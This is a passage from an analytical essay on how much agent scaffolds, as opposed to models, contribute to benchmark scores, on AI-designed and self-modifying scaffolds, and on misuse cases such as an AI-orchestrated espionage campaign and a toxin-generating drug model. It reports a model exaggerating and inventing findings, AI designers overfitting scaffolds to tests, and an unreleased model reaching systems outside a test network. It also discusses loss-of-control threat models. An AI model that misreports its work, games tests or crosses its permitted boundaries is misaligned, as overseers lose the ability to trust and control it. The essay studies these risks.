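Liu and Han ran seven models in three widely used scaffolds, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks they used, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison. Rerunning the same scaffold also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%.

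A single run can be misleading. In Liu and Han's first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on a larger set of tasks, the best scaffold scored only 0.2 points higher than the worst. When they repeated the test, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, a statistically significant difference. Across both runs combined, no difference between scaffolds was significant.

Some differences were too large to dismiss as noise, but they didn't always favour the same scaffold. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, it scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent over two runs.

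METR also found little difference between well-developed scaffolds. It compared its own with Claude Code and Codex by measuring time horizons, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete with a given reliability. When METR repeatedly resampled the data at random, Claude Code beat its simple loop in 50.7% of the samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat its more elaborate scaffold in only 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR notes that developers mostly use these products interactively, with a person checking the work, whereas in its tests the agents worked alone.

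*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The best and worst scaffolds differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The first two models solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for a difference. The scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variance and the model only 2.7%. Nearly all the rest came from differences between tasks and between individual attempts. Without those, the model's share is about 80% and the scaffold's 9%, close to Bulut's figures for the crossed runs.

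The next table puts the studies on a similar footing. The last four rows come from applying the method above to published figures.

| Comparison | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulut, all SWE-bench Verified runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| Bulut, crossed runs only | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Bulut, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Dan and colleagues | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Yao and colleagues, ten models | 51% | 11% | 38% |
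| Yao and colleagues, without Qwen3.8-27B | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3% | 88% | 9% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, since Bulut used log-odds and the pair column includes different amounts of luck. Removing one model from Yao and colleagues' table moves 20 points from the pair to the model, which shows how much these shares depend on which systems were tested. Large scaffold effects tend to appear when one scaffold lacks something important, when a weak model can't use a scaffold effectively, or when the models are nearly equal. If several good general scaffolds run models of very different strengths, the model accounts for most of the variance.

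The choice of scaffold can have little effect on an agent's score but a large effect on what the agent costs to run. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, by Vats and Golev, found that scaffolds running the same model differed by 0 to 8 points in score, but by up to 40-fold in tokens used per solved task.

### The scaffold's share is not the human share

The scaffold's share of an agent's score can be completely different from the share of the solution that people supplied, even though people wrote the scaffold.

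The Qwen result is a good example of a scaffold having a large effect without supplying any of the solution. Claude Code prompted the model to continue when a response reached the length limit, and OpenCode didn't. On the larger set of tasks, 34 of OpenCode's attempts ended with a cut-off response, and 33 of those failed. These cutoffs probably explain much of the 8-to-9-point gap, although raising the limit produced only a modest improvement that could have been luck. Telling a model to continue requires no knowledge of the bug it is fixing. The memory settings that tripled a score on ARC-AGI-3 also contained no solutions. A model without any tools can't edit a file at all, so a basic shell could account for its entire score without contributing any ideas about the repair.

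The words "write an equation" gave the pencil pipeline most of its method, but a hint that useful can add nothing to the scaffold's measured share. Suppose a designer adds such a hint to both scaffolds in the invented table, and all four scores rise by 10 points. The model, scaffold and interaction shares stay the same, because they measure only the differences between the scores. The same is true of any hint that every scaffold in a comparison contains.

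The method also treats all differences between scaffolds alike. Kapoor and colleagues withdrew the results of one airline customer-service scaffold after they found that its worked examples included tasks from the test. Any points the scaffold gained from those examples would look the same in a table of scores as points gained from a better search tool.

Asking whether the scaffold or the model makes the decisions can be more informative. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* distinguishes three levels of scaffold help in its experiments. At the first, the scaffold carries out every important step and the model fills in blanks. At the second, the scaffold handles the mechanical work, but the model decides whether to retry or skip a step after a fault. At the third, the model does everything. Models tended to tie at the first level because the scaffold left them so few chances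 to make mistakes.

The model's share of the score also includes human work, such as training it to work in a particular scaffold. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models trained on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when they moved to another. The people who chose the training data caused this drop, although it would appear in a comparison of scores as a poor match between model and scaffold.

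### How could someone measure the human share?

A direct measure of the human contribution to an agent's score would have to start with what the scaffold's designers knew and did. Zhang and colleagues propose a disclosure card that lists a scaffold's tools, budgets, memory, retry rules and points where a person must approve an action. The card would be a useful start, but it describes only the finished scaffold, and two identical scaffolds can have very different histories. One team might have written its rules before seeing any of the tasks, while another added the same rules one at a time as its agent failed.

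To measure how much the scaffold's task-specific content contributes, the team would remove every instruction, example, rule and tool that would be useless for unrelated tasks, then run the scaffold again. Suppose the weak model's score in the bespoke scaffold falls from 60 to 30. Of the 40 points the bespoke scaffold had added, 30 depended on knowledge of the task and 10 came from general improvements. OpenAI's researchers made a similar comparison when they scored o1-ioi's programs with and without its selection strategy. The strong model needs its own test because it might have worked out the same rules for itself.

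Records of designer hours should separate time spent on general engineering from time spent studying the task. They could also show whether designers spent more time on some models than on others. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks adjusting scaffolds for two models in its time-horizon study and less on the others. But hours are a poor measure of insight, since an expert can write a decisive hint in a minute.

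*Changes made after seeing results.* Most software teams already keep a dated history of their code. If they also recorded each test score, readers could see which rules the team added after a failure and how many versions it tried. For the GAIA study, Starace similarly registered the design before collecting the data and listed later departures from it.

After freezing the scaffold, the team would run it on held-out tasks with and without the task-specific text. If the text added 30 points on the old tasks and 5 on the new ones, most of its value came from fitting the old ones. Yao and colleagues picked the best scaffold for each model on some tasks and tested the choices on others. Compared with using one scaffold for every model, the average score changed by at most 0.14 points, although the share of tasks completed perfectly rose by about 2.5 to 2.7 points. These results suggest that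 testing on new tasks can matter even for ordinary choices between scaffolds.

Even with all this evidence, someone would have to decide what counts as task-specific. An instruction to run the tests before submitting is useful for nearly all programming but useless for booking a flight. Two people who didn't write the scaffold could label its text independently and publish both sets of labels, so readers could see how much the result depends on the borderline cases.

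## Is the objection answered if an AI designs the scaffold?

Letting an AI design the scaffold partly answers the objection to hand-engineered pipelines, which is that people did the thinking in advance. The model chooses the steps, the prompts and the rules for retrying, so people don't have to, and AI-designed scaffolds have beaten several hand-built ones. But many of them help less on new tasks than their headline scores suggest, and people still supply the starting point and the tests. Models that build their own tools while working on an unfamiliar task answer the objection better.

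### How the search works

In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) used GPT-4 in a search loop to design scaffolds for a weaker model, GPT-3.5.

1. GPT-4 read an archive of earlier scaffolds and their scores. The archive started with hand-made designs, such as one in which several copies of a model debate the answer.
2. GPT-4 described a new idea, wrote it as code and reviewed it twice to make sure it was new.
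3. Software ran the scaffold on practice questions. If the code failed, GPT-4 had up to five chances to fix it.
4. The scaffold and its score went into the archive, and the loop began again.

After 30 rounds, the best scaffold scored 79.4 out of 100 on a reading test, compared with 65.8 for the best hand-made design. On maths word problems it got 53.4% right, compared with 39.0%. The gain on graduate-level science questions was only 3 points, which is within the margin of error. Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 didn't know enough science for any scaffold to help much. (GPT-4 also named its designs, and McDermott would have enjoyed "Structured Multimodal Feedback Loop", a scaffold for problems that consist entirely of text.)

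In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) removed the separate designer. Their system is a coding agent that edits its own code, so an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at improving itself. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change will help. Their system instead tries changes and measures the results.

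It began with one agent that had a shell and a basic file editor. In each round, software picked an agent from the archive, favouring high scorers with few descendants. That agent read the logs of its own attempts, proposed a feature and added it to its code. The new version joined the archive if it could still edit code. After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20% to 50%. The useful changes included viewing part of a file instead of the whole file, and making several attempts at a repair and choosing the best.

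*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gave the designer, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, much more to read. The designer could search the code, scores and complete logs of every earlier scaffold. On a text classification task, the median scaffold scored 34.6% when the designer saw only code and scores, 34.9% when it also saw summaries of the logs, and 50.0% when it could read the full logs.

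In one run on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the AI designer debugged a scaffold much as a good human engineer would. The starting scaffold scored 64.4%. The first two revisions fixed different suspected bugs, but both also added instructions to clean up, and they scored 58.9% and 57.8%. In the third round, the designer noticed this common factor and concluded that agents were deleting things they still needed. It went back to the original prompt, and the score recovered to 63.3%. After three more failures, it stopped changing how the agent worked and instead had the scaffold list the computer's files and installed programming languages before the agent started. This version was the best of the run.

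### Do the designs work elsewhere?

All three teams tried their scaffolds on tasks or models they hadn't used in the search. The comparison column gives the best hand-made scaffold for the first and third systems, and the starting agent for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

| Searched on | Then tried on | Comparison | AI-designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues: maths problems | Another set of maths problems | 43.6 | 69.5 |
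| | Reading test | 65.8 | 71.9 |
| Hu and colleagues: small ARC puzzles, GPT-3.5 | Same puzzles, Claude Sonnet | 39.3 | 48.3 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine: SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| | SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| | Polyglot, a test in several programming languages | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| Meta-Harness: three classification datasets | Nine other datasets | 70.2 | 73.1 |

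Lee and colleagues also found a way to retrieve solved examples that raised scores on 200 olympiad-level problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which were not used in the search. Ordinary keyword retrieval alone raised scores by 3.4 points.

These results show that the scaffolds did more than memorize answers, but some of the gains are less impressive than they look. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower in the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had, so that agent was probably holding the newer model back, and much of the 40-point improvement may have come from removing that handicap. The table also shows only the best of three ARC scaffolds. With Claude Sonnet, the other two scored 38.7 and 39.7, about the same as the best hand-made design.

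In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) measured how much the starting point matters. They asked five models to improve scaffolds for GAIA, the set of research questions that Starace also used, and scored the results on held-out questions. On average, the models closed 31% of the gap to a perfect score when they started from a stub that didn't work, 16% when they started from OpenCode, a ready-made coding agent, and 2% when they started from a good research agent. The best model's scaffolds built from the stub averaged 45%, while OpenHands, another ready-made agent, scored 51% unchanged. Newer models designed better scaffolds than older ones, however, so this comparison may not hold for long.

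Scores on the tasks used for the search also tend to overstate how well the winner performs. The best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot search scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided it and 30.7% on the full benchmark. Meta-Harness scored 76.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 74.7% for the best of its starting scaffolds, but Lee and colleagues searched and scored on the same 89 tasks, and the difference is one or two tasks.

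### Would it be better just to try again?

Searching for a better scaffold involves many attempts at the benchmark's tasks. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked whether using those attempts to solve the tasks directly would work as well. In July 2026 they ran three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark, and allowed each method five rounds. The first column below shows the average score when the methods got no test results, so the model had to judge its own work. The second shows the share of tasks solved at least once when the methods got test results.

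| Method | No test results | With test results |
|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One evolving scaffold for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| A scaffold adapted to each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Without test results, the evolved scaffold did slightly worse than the one it started from, and repeated sampling did best. With test results, most of the evolved scaffold's apparent 11-point gain came from having five attempts, since it averaged only 69.7% on a single attempt.

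Wang and colleagues then split the benchmark, using 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing a scaffold and 34 for the final test. The average score on the final test was 63.2% both before and after the search. The AI designer had added sensible rules, such as saving some output before time ran out, but they didn't help with the hardest tasks. It could also fit a scaffold to a test, as a person can. When it adapted a scaffold to one task, it often just wrote down the fix. For one task it recorded which version of a program to install, and for another it put facts about the dataset in the prompt.

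Equal budgets put a scaffold that many people will reuse at a slight disadvantage, because its designer runs the search only once, whereas repeated sampling takes five attempts on every new task. That advantage matters only if the scaffold improves scores on new tasks, and here it didn't. However, Wang and colleagues tested just one search method and switched off the part that looks for existing designs elsewhere. Their result gives good reason to doubt gains measured on the search tasks, but it doesn't invalidate Meta-Harness's gain on nine new datasets.

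*Self-Harness* (2026) describes a more cautious search. A model proposes small edits to its own scaffold and keeps only those that improve results without causing serious failures on held-out tasks. This should prevent the crudest overfitting, but if the search uses the same held-out tasks to judge every edit, the scaffold can gradually overfit to those too, so the final test needs new tasks.

### Why did the games come out differently?

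Wang and colleagues got a much better result on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. They started with VISTA, the human-built scaffold for interactive games, and switched off its memory. One group of agents kept this scaffold fixed and revised their strategy as they played. Another could write notes between moves, and a third could also write tools and reusable instructions.

| Model | Fixed scaffold | Notes | Notes, tools and instructions |
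|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 59.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 25.9 | 38.2 |

The full version improved on the fixed scaffold by about 80% for both models. This doesn't contradict the Terminal-Bench result, partly because the 67.4% there came from one scaffold used for every task, whereas these agents adapted theirs to each game. On Terminal-Bench, adapting the scaffold to each task also did slightly better than revising attempts (71.8% to 69.3%), but slightly worse when test results were available. The games experiment didn't include five separate attempts, the method that did best on Terminal-Bench without test results.

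The tasks also differ. Wang and colleagues point out that a shell and a simple prompt are enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks that agents can solve, so the remaining failures probably come from the model. An agent has more to learn in an unfamiliar game, and every move gives it some feedback. The scoring also helps, because running a program doesn't count as a move.

In the symbol-matching game TR87, for example, GPT-5.6 Terra misread the symbols on the screen. When it could only write notes, it recorded a long list of failed combinations and had cleared one of six levels after 1,415 actions. When it could write tools, it made one that read the symbols pixel by pixel and another that checked whether two symbols matched after rotation or reflection. It then finished the game in 256 actions.

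### Building a scaffold from almost nothing

Continual Harness, from Karten and colleagues, starts with much less than VISTA gave those agents. It automates the adjustments that Joel Zhang made by hand during Gemini's first Pokémon run.

The agent starts without memories, game tools or advice about the game. As it plays, it can edit four things: its main prompt, a store of facts, a set of small programs called skills, and helpers for particular jobs. Every so often, a separate model call (the Refiner) rereads the record of play and edits all four without restarting the game. For instance, if the agent works out how a door opens, the Refiner can save the rule as a fact and the sequence of moves as a skill.

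In Pokémon Red and Emerald, Continual Harness reached early and middle milestones about as efficiently as a hand-built scaffold. Its developers describe it as closing most of the gap with the hand-built version, which suggests that the latter kept a small lead. The comparison doesn't cover the later parts of the games, where Zhang had needed his boulder helper, but in the parts it covers, the model replaced most of what the human designers had contributed.

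Karten and colleagues then tested Continual Harness on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with Gemini 3.1 Pro. It scored 20.5% for $774, while Hermes, a general agent with the same model and the same access to the games, scored 8.3% for $5,674. Hermes also wrote useful programs but usually discarded them after one use. In Continual Harness, 62% of actions came from saved skills.

Continual Harness needed 1.5 times as many actions as people on the levels it completed, and Hermes needed 15.3 times as many. This exaggerates the difference in efficiency, because the researchers stopped Continual Harness whenever a level took more than five times the human number of actions, so its average leaves out any levels it would have finished more slowly. The stopping rule can't explain much of the gap in scores, though, because a level finished with 15 times the human number of actions earns only about 0.4%.

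### What do people still choose?

Someone could object that even if a model designed the scaffold, people designed the search that found it. If another model designed the search, people must have set up that model's work, and so on. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes systems called Hyperagents that can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves, which the Darwin Gödel Machine can't do. A person still has to start the process.

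People still design the system that designs the scaffold, but this matters only if they build solutions into it. The search procedure usually contains none, since it could be used on almost any software. Most of Continual Harness contains none either, although its developers adjusted it for ARC-AGI-3 by running the Refiner after each lost game and each new level.

The starting scaffold can already contain much of the solution. Meta-Harness's Terminal-Bench scaffold inherited nearly everything from a strong hand-built one and added about 80 lines. For the ARC puzzles, Hu and colleagues required every scaffold to write a program for the rule, as Greenblatt had, and supplied a function to test it. The search could find new ways to use that method without having to discover it. A starting scaffold that provides a shell and a file editor contains much less of the solution.

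The benchmark sets which skill the search should improve, but not how to improve it. It reveals solutions only if the same tasks, or very similar ones, appear in the final test. Chollet's rule that tasks must be new to the system's developer should therefore apply to AI designers as well. If a model has studied the tasks before writing the scaffold, they are no longer new to the developer.

The success signal is easy to overlook because it contains no method, but in the Terminal-Bench experiment, knowing which of five separate attempts had passed raised the score from 72.3% to 82.0%. Whoever wrote the tests had already worked out how to recognize a correct answer, and an agent doing the same job in an office might not have any tests. A game that announces a new level is different, because human players get that signal too.

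Another question is which AI deserves the credit. GPT-4 designed scaffolds for GPT-3.5, and Claude Opus 4.6 designed the olympiad retrieval system for much smaller models. The designs are evidence of what the designers could do, but little evidence of what the models inside them could do.

### Designed beforehand or made on the spot

If a model spends two weeks improving a scaffold for one benchmark, the result is still a bespoke pipeline. The model's engineering is impressive, but the scaffold may be as narrow as a hand-built one. For example, Meta-Harness's olympiad scaffold uses keywords to sort problems into combinatorics, geometry, number theory and everything else, then retrieves examples differently for each group. A person could have written those rules, and they would not help outside mathematics.

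A tool that a model writes while solving a new task is part of its solution. GPT-5.6 Terra had to discover that it was misreading the symbols in TR87 before it could write a program to read them, and nobody had told it that rotations mattered. GPT-6 Astra's maze solvers and o3's brute-force checks are similar. The 2026 survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes a software agent called Live-SWE-Agent that changes its own tools during a repair.

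People still gave these models somewhere to write and run code, but that is closer to giving a student a computer than giving them a worksheet. The tools the models write also don't have to work on anything else. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote 17 for TR87, roughly one for each arrangement of symbols. Most would be useless in another game, where the test would be whether the model could write new ones.

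## Can a human-built pipeline be dangerous without a general agent inside it?

A human-built pipeline can cause some kinds of harm without a general agent inside it, because skilled people can do the planning and use models for speed and scale. If criminals empty a bank's accounts with a hand-built pipeline, the bank loses the same amount of money whether a person or a model came up with the plan. A result that depends on a custom scaffold is weaker evidence of general agency, but its effects are no smaller.

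An attack needs a goal, a plan and enough labour to carry it out. Many people have harmful goals and some have the expertise to plan, but a few experts can only work on a few targets at a time. A model that does the routine work removes that limit, even if it could never have made the plan.

Other dangers depend on a system making its own plans in situations its designers never considered. A pipeline's success is poor evidence about those.

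### Drexler's alternative to a general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) described how AI could become capable of almost anything without any single system being a general agent. He imagined a large collection of AI services, each doing a bounded task with limited resources. For example, a superhuman translation service might know a great deal about history and chemistry, but it would take in one text, produce a translation and stop.

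Some services would combine others, and some would develop new ones for tasks that no existing service could do. The whole collection could then do whatever a general agent could, and Drexler thought this would leave little reason to build an agent that rewrites itself. The pencil pipeline is a small version of the same idea.

Drexler saw bounded services as a safer path because they don't need long-term goals. But if broad capability doesn't require a general agent, people with bad intentions don't have to wait for one. Drexler accepted that services could help such people and make dangerous agents easier to build. He also warned that linked services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

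In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that separate services could compete with unified agents, because many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing that post, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and update it constantly, and couldn't see how a service that understood the ideas would share that impression with a service that wrote about them. Ngo also argued that many tasks draw on the same abilities, so it would be more efficient to put them in one system.

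Ngo also expected agents to emerge in other ways. A service that combines other services to do any task would need to understand the world broadly and plan far ahead. And once an AI gives better strategic advice than a company's chief executive, the company has little reason to keep that executive.

Developers now train one general model and use it for thousands of tasks, which mostly supports Ngo on efficiency. But this objection is about which kind of system will win in the long run. A hand-built pipeline can hurt someone if it gets past the defences, even if a general agent would outperform it.

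### Finding flaws in software

The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, shows what experts can do with models in a pipeline. Seven teams built systems that find and fix flaws in open-source software without human help. For the 2025 final, the organizers planted 63 flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of them and fixed 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task.

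They also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18 of these, with 11 fixes. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a detailed study of the final, counted 25, with 12 fixes.

The $152 figure makes the work sound cheaper than it was. Zhang and colleagues report what share of its budgets the winning system used, which works out to about $103,000 of computing and model credits for 53 software projects, or nearly $2,000 per project. DARPA must have counted many tasks per project or left out some costs. Running costs also don't include the time the teams spent building their systems.

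The top three systems divided the planning between people and models differently.

| System | Approach | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | Many independent methods, including eight repair agents | 392.8 |
| Buttercup | Experts fixed the steps and used models only where older tools fell short | 219.4 |
| RoboDuck | Models worked with as much autonomy as possible | 210.7 |

Buttercup's designers avoided the most advanced reasoning models because they believed a mid-range model would be enough if experts divided the problem well. Buttercup's second-place finish gives this view some support, though RoboDuck would have finished ahead of it without a 16-point penalty for inaccurate submissions. Both systems stopped working partway through the final.

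The models did contribute. Zhang and colleagues tried fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. Fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The finalists found 22 that it missed, and Zhang and colleagues credit most of that improvement to language models.

These systems were built for defence, but attackers look for flaws too. An attacker would still have to turn a flaw into a successful intrusion, which the contest didn't test.

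The final also showed how easily a pipeline can break. One system produced more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw and then crashed. Some failed on projects whose testing setup differed slightly from the usual one. Cybersecurity Dive reported in 2026 that the teams had since found 83 flaws in more than 30 real projects, but had to modify their systems first. Trail of Bits, the company behind Buttercup, built an entirely new system to examine medical device software.

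Attackers would have the same trouble whenever they moved to a new kind of target. But the need for experts is a weaker protection than it seems, because software is easy to copy. DARPA required the finalists to release their systems publicly, so other people can start from years of expert work, though they may still need an expert when something breaks.

### Who ran the 2025 espionage campaign?

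Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack on about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had built an attack framework around Claude Code. The group succeeded against only a handful of its targets.

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People built the framework, chose the targets and approved each major escalation, making perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

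These shares measure effort, not importance. Choosing a target, for example, takes very little time but determines everything that follows. The estimate also seems to leave out building the framework, where much of the designers' thinking would have gone.

It is unclear who divided the campaign into steps. Anthropic said in its public announcement that the attackers had broken the work into small tasks, but said in its full report that the framework used Claude to do this. If Claude divided the work, the campaign is much better evidence of general agency.

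Outside experts had broader doubts. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Murray (2025) noted that Anthropic hadn't published the technical traces that would let other organizations check whether the same group had attacked them. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes Dan Tentler, a security company founder, who doubted that the attackers could get models to do what nobody else could.

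Anthropic reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its results. Murray suggested this might explain the low success rate.

The exact share of the work AI did matters less for the victims than for the debate about autonomy. Even if AI did only half the work, it could have let the group pursue more targets at once. But this pipeline had a fairly general agent inside it. The group put Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, inside a custom framework and kept the main decisions for itself.

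### A drug-discovery program turned toward poisons

An older demonstration involved no AI agent. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that uses AI to look for new medicines, had to give a talk on how its technology could be misused, so it steered its molecule generator toward toxic substances instead of away from them. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that the software produced 40,000 candidates within hours, including a known nerve agent and new molecules that appeared even more toxic.

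The generator had no goals and couldn't plan anything beyond the next molecule. Researchers with long experience in drug discovery chose the new purpose and already had software that suited it.

The company didn't make or test any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in cancer drug research, rightly treats the demonstration as evidence that the software was easy to redirect, not that the new molecules were toxic. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that past weapons programs have often failed to achieve in practice what seemed possible in theory.

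As in automated science, producing a list of candidates was the easy part. Making a weapon would still require skill, materials and a laboratory. The demonstration therefore supports the limited but serious concern that a narrow tool can speed up one step for people who can already do the others.

### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

In all these cases, people supplied the purpose. *Misuse* means that somebody deliberately uses a system to cause harm, so the system doesn't need harmful goals of its own. The espionage campaign was misuse, and the drug-discovery demonstration was a warning about it.

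An *accident*, in which a system causes harm that nobody wanted, doesn't require general agency either. When Zhang and colleagues had Claude Code repair the planted flaws, 53 of its repairs passed the automatic checks, but human reviewers found that 20 of those were wrong. One faulty repair in the study stopped a crash but gave images the wrong colours at their edges. A similar mistake in hospital software could be dangerous, even if the system had only been asked to fix a bug.

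*Loss of control* means a system pursues something its operators don't want and they can't reliably stop it. This usually requires general agency, because the system has to deal with obstacles nobody planned for. If someone revokes a password the system needs, a fixed pipeline will probably report an error and stop, while a general agent might look for another way in.

The main arguments about AI risk therefore require different evidence. A good pipeline would be enough to let ten experts do the work of a thousand. To escape human control and gather resources for itself, an AI would have to plan across many unfamiliar situations. Drexler's worry about linked services falls somewhere between these cases, since several narrow parts might behave like an agent when combined.

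The argument that AI could make an unskilled person dangerous depends only partly on general agents. That person can't supply the plan, so the software has to. A general agent could do this, but so could a pipeline that an expert wrote and shared, as long as the target resembled the ones the expert had in mind.

### Does the distinction still matter?

General-purpose agents now do much of the work that once needed a custom-built pipeline. In August 2026, OpenAI tested its then-unreleased model Astra. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities based on the results and expert assessments. Anthropic had already decided that its Claude Mythos Preview model was too dangerous to release publicly.

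The distinction is becoming less important for misuse. If a model can both plan and carry out an attack, attackers don't need to write a detailed scaffold, though they might still want one to save money. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits, which has a competing system, told Cybersecurity Dive that companies might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on a general model's tokens and get little useful information about their flaws. His estimate isn't neutral, but a pipeline that directs a cheaper model to the right places could plausibly cost much less.

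Where defenders should concentrate also depends on whether most of the skill is in the scaffold or the model. If it is in the scaffold, they need to watch the few groups that can build one. If it is in the model, anyone with access could be a threat, so the developer's control over access matters more.

The distinction between a human-built pipeline and a general agent is as important as ever for loss of control. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during an internal cyber test. OpenAI responded by tightening its restrictions on network access and permissions, and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

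Even a simple scanning program can stray outside a test network if someone configures it badly, so this incident doesn't prove loss of control. It would be much more worrying if the model had understood the boundary and found its own way around it. Investigators would need to know what the model's instructions were, what barriers it met and whether anything in the scaffold directed it to the outside systems.

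### Testing for danger with a bespoke scaffold

Tests of whether a model could help attackers should include a custom scaffold, because attackers will use one if they can.

Developers broadly accept this in their safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists full elicitation as a shared element, meaning that developers intend to test models in ways that don't underestimate their abilities. For cyberattacks, this should include trying task-specific scaffolds that a capable attacker could build.

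A general scaffold alone can leave many flaws unfixed. The AI Cyber Challenge finalists repaired 16 planted flaws that neither Claude Code nor a simple repair agent could fix, even though Zhang and colleagues gave both agents proof of each flaw. The finalists also used other models, so their scaffolds may not explain the whole difference.

Whether a human-built pipeline is dangerous also depends on the definition of danger. OpenAI treats a model's cyber capability as "High" if it can develop working attacks on well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws, or if it can meaningfully assist with complex intrusions. A model could meet the second condition while people did all the planning. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists loss of control separately from cyber offence, which makes sense because a model could pose one danger without the other.

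Testers can also give a model too much help. If their scaffold already contains a finished attack, almost any model will look dangerous. They should compare what the same experts can do with and without the model. In the AI Cyber Challenge, fuzzing alone found 34 of the planted flaws and the finalists' systems found 54, so the models and the rest of the scaffolds added roughly 20. A fairer comparison would give the experts time to build the best system they could without a language model.

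Safety tests can't cover scaffolds that haven't been written yet. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's safety framework, quotes OpenAI as regarding any one-time attempt to draw out a model's capabilities as a lower bound. A model that passes a test could later become more dangerous, without any change to its weights, if somebody builds a better pipeline around it. The developer can test the model again and restrict access if it runs the model on its own servers, but it can't take back weights that people have already downloaded.
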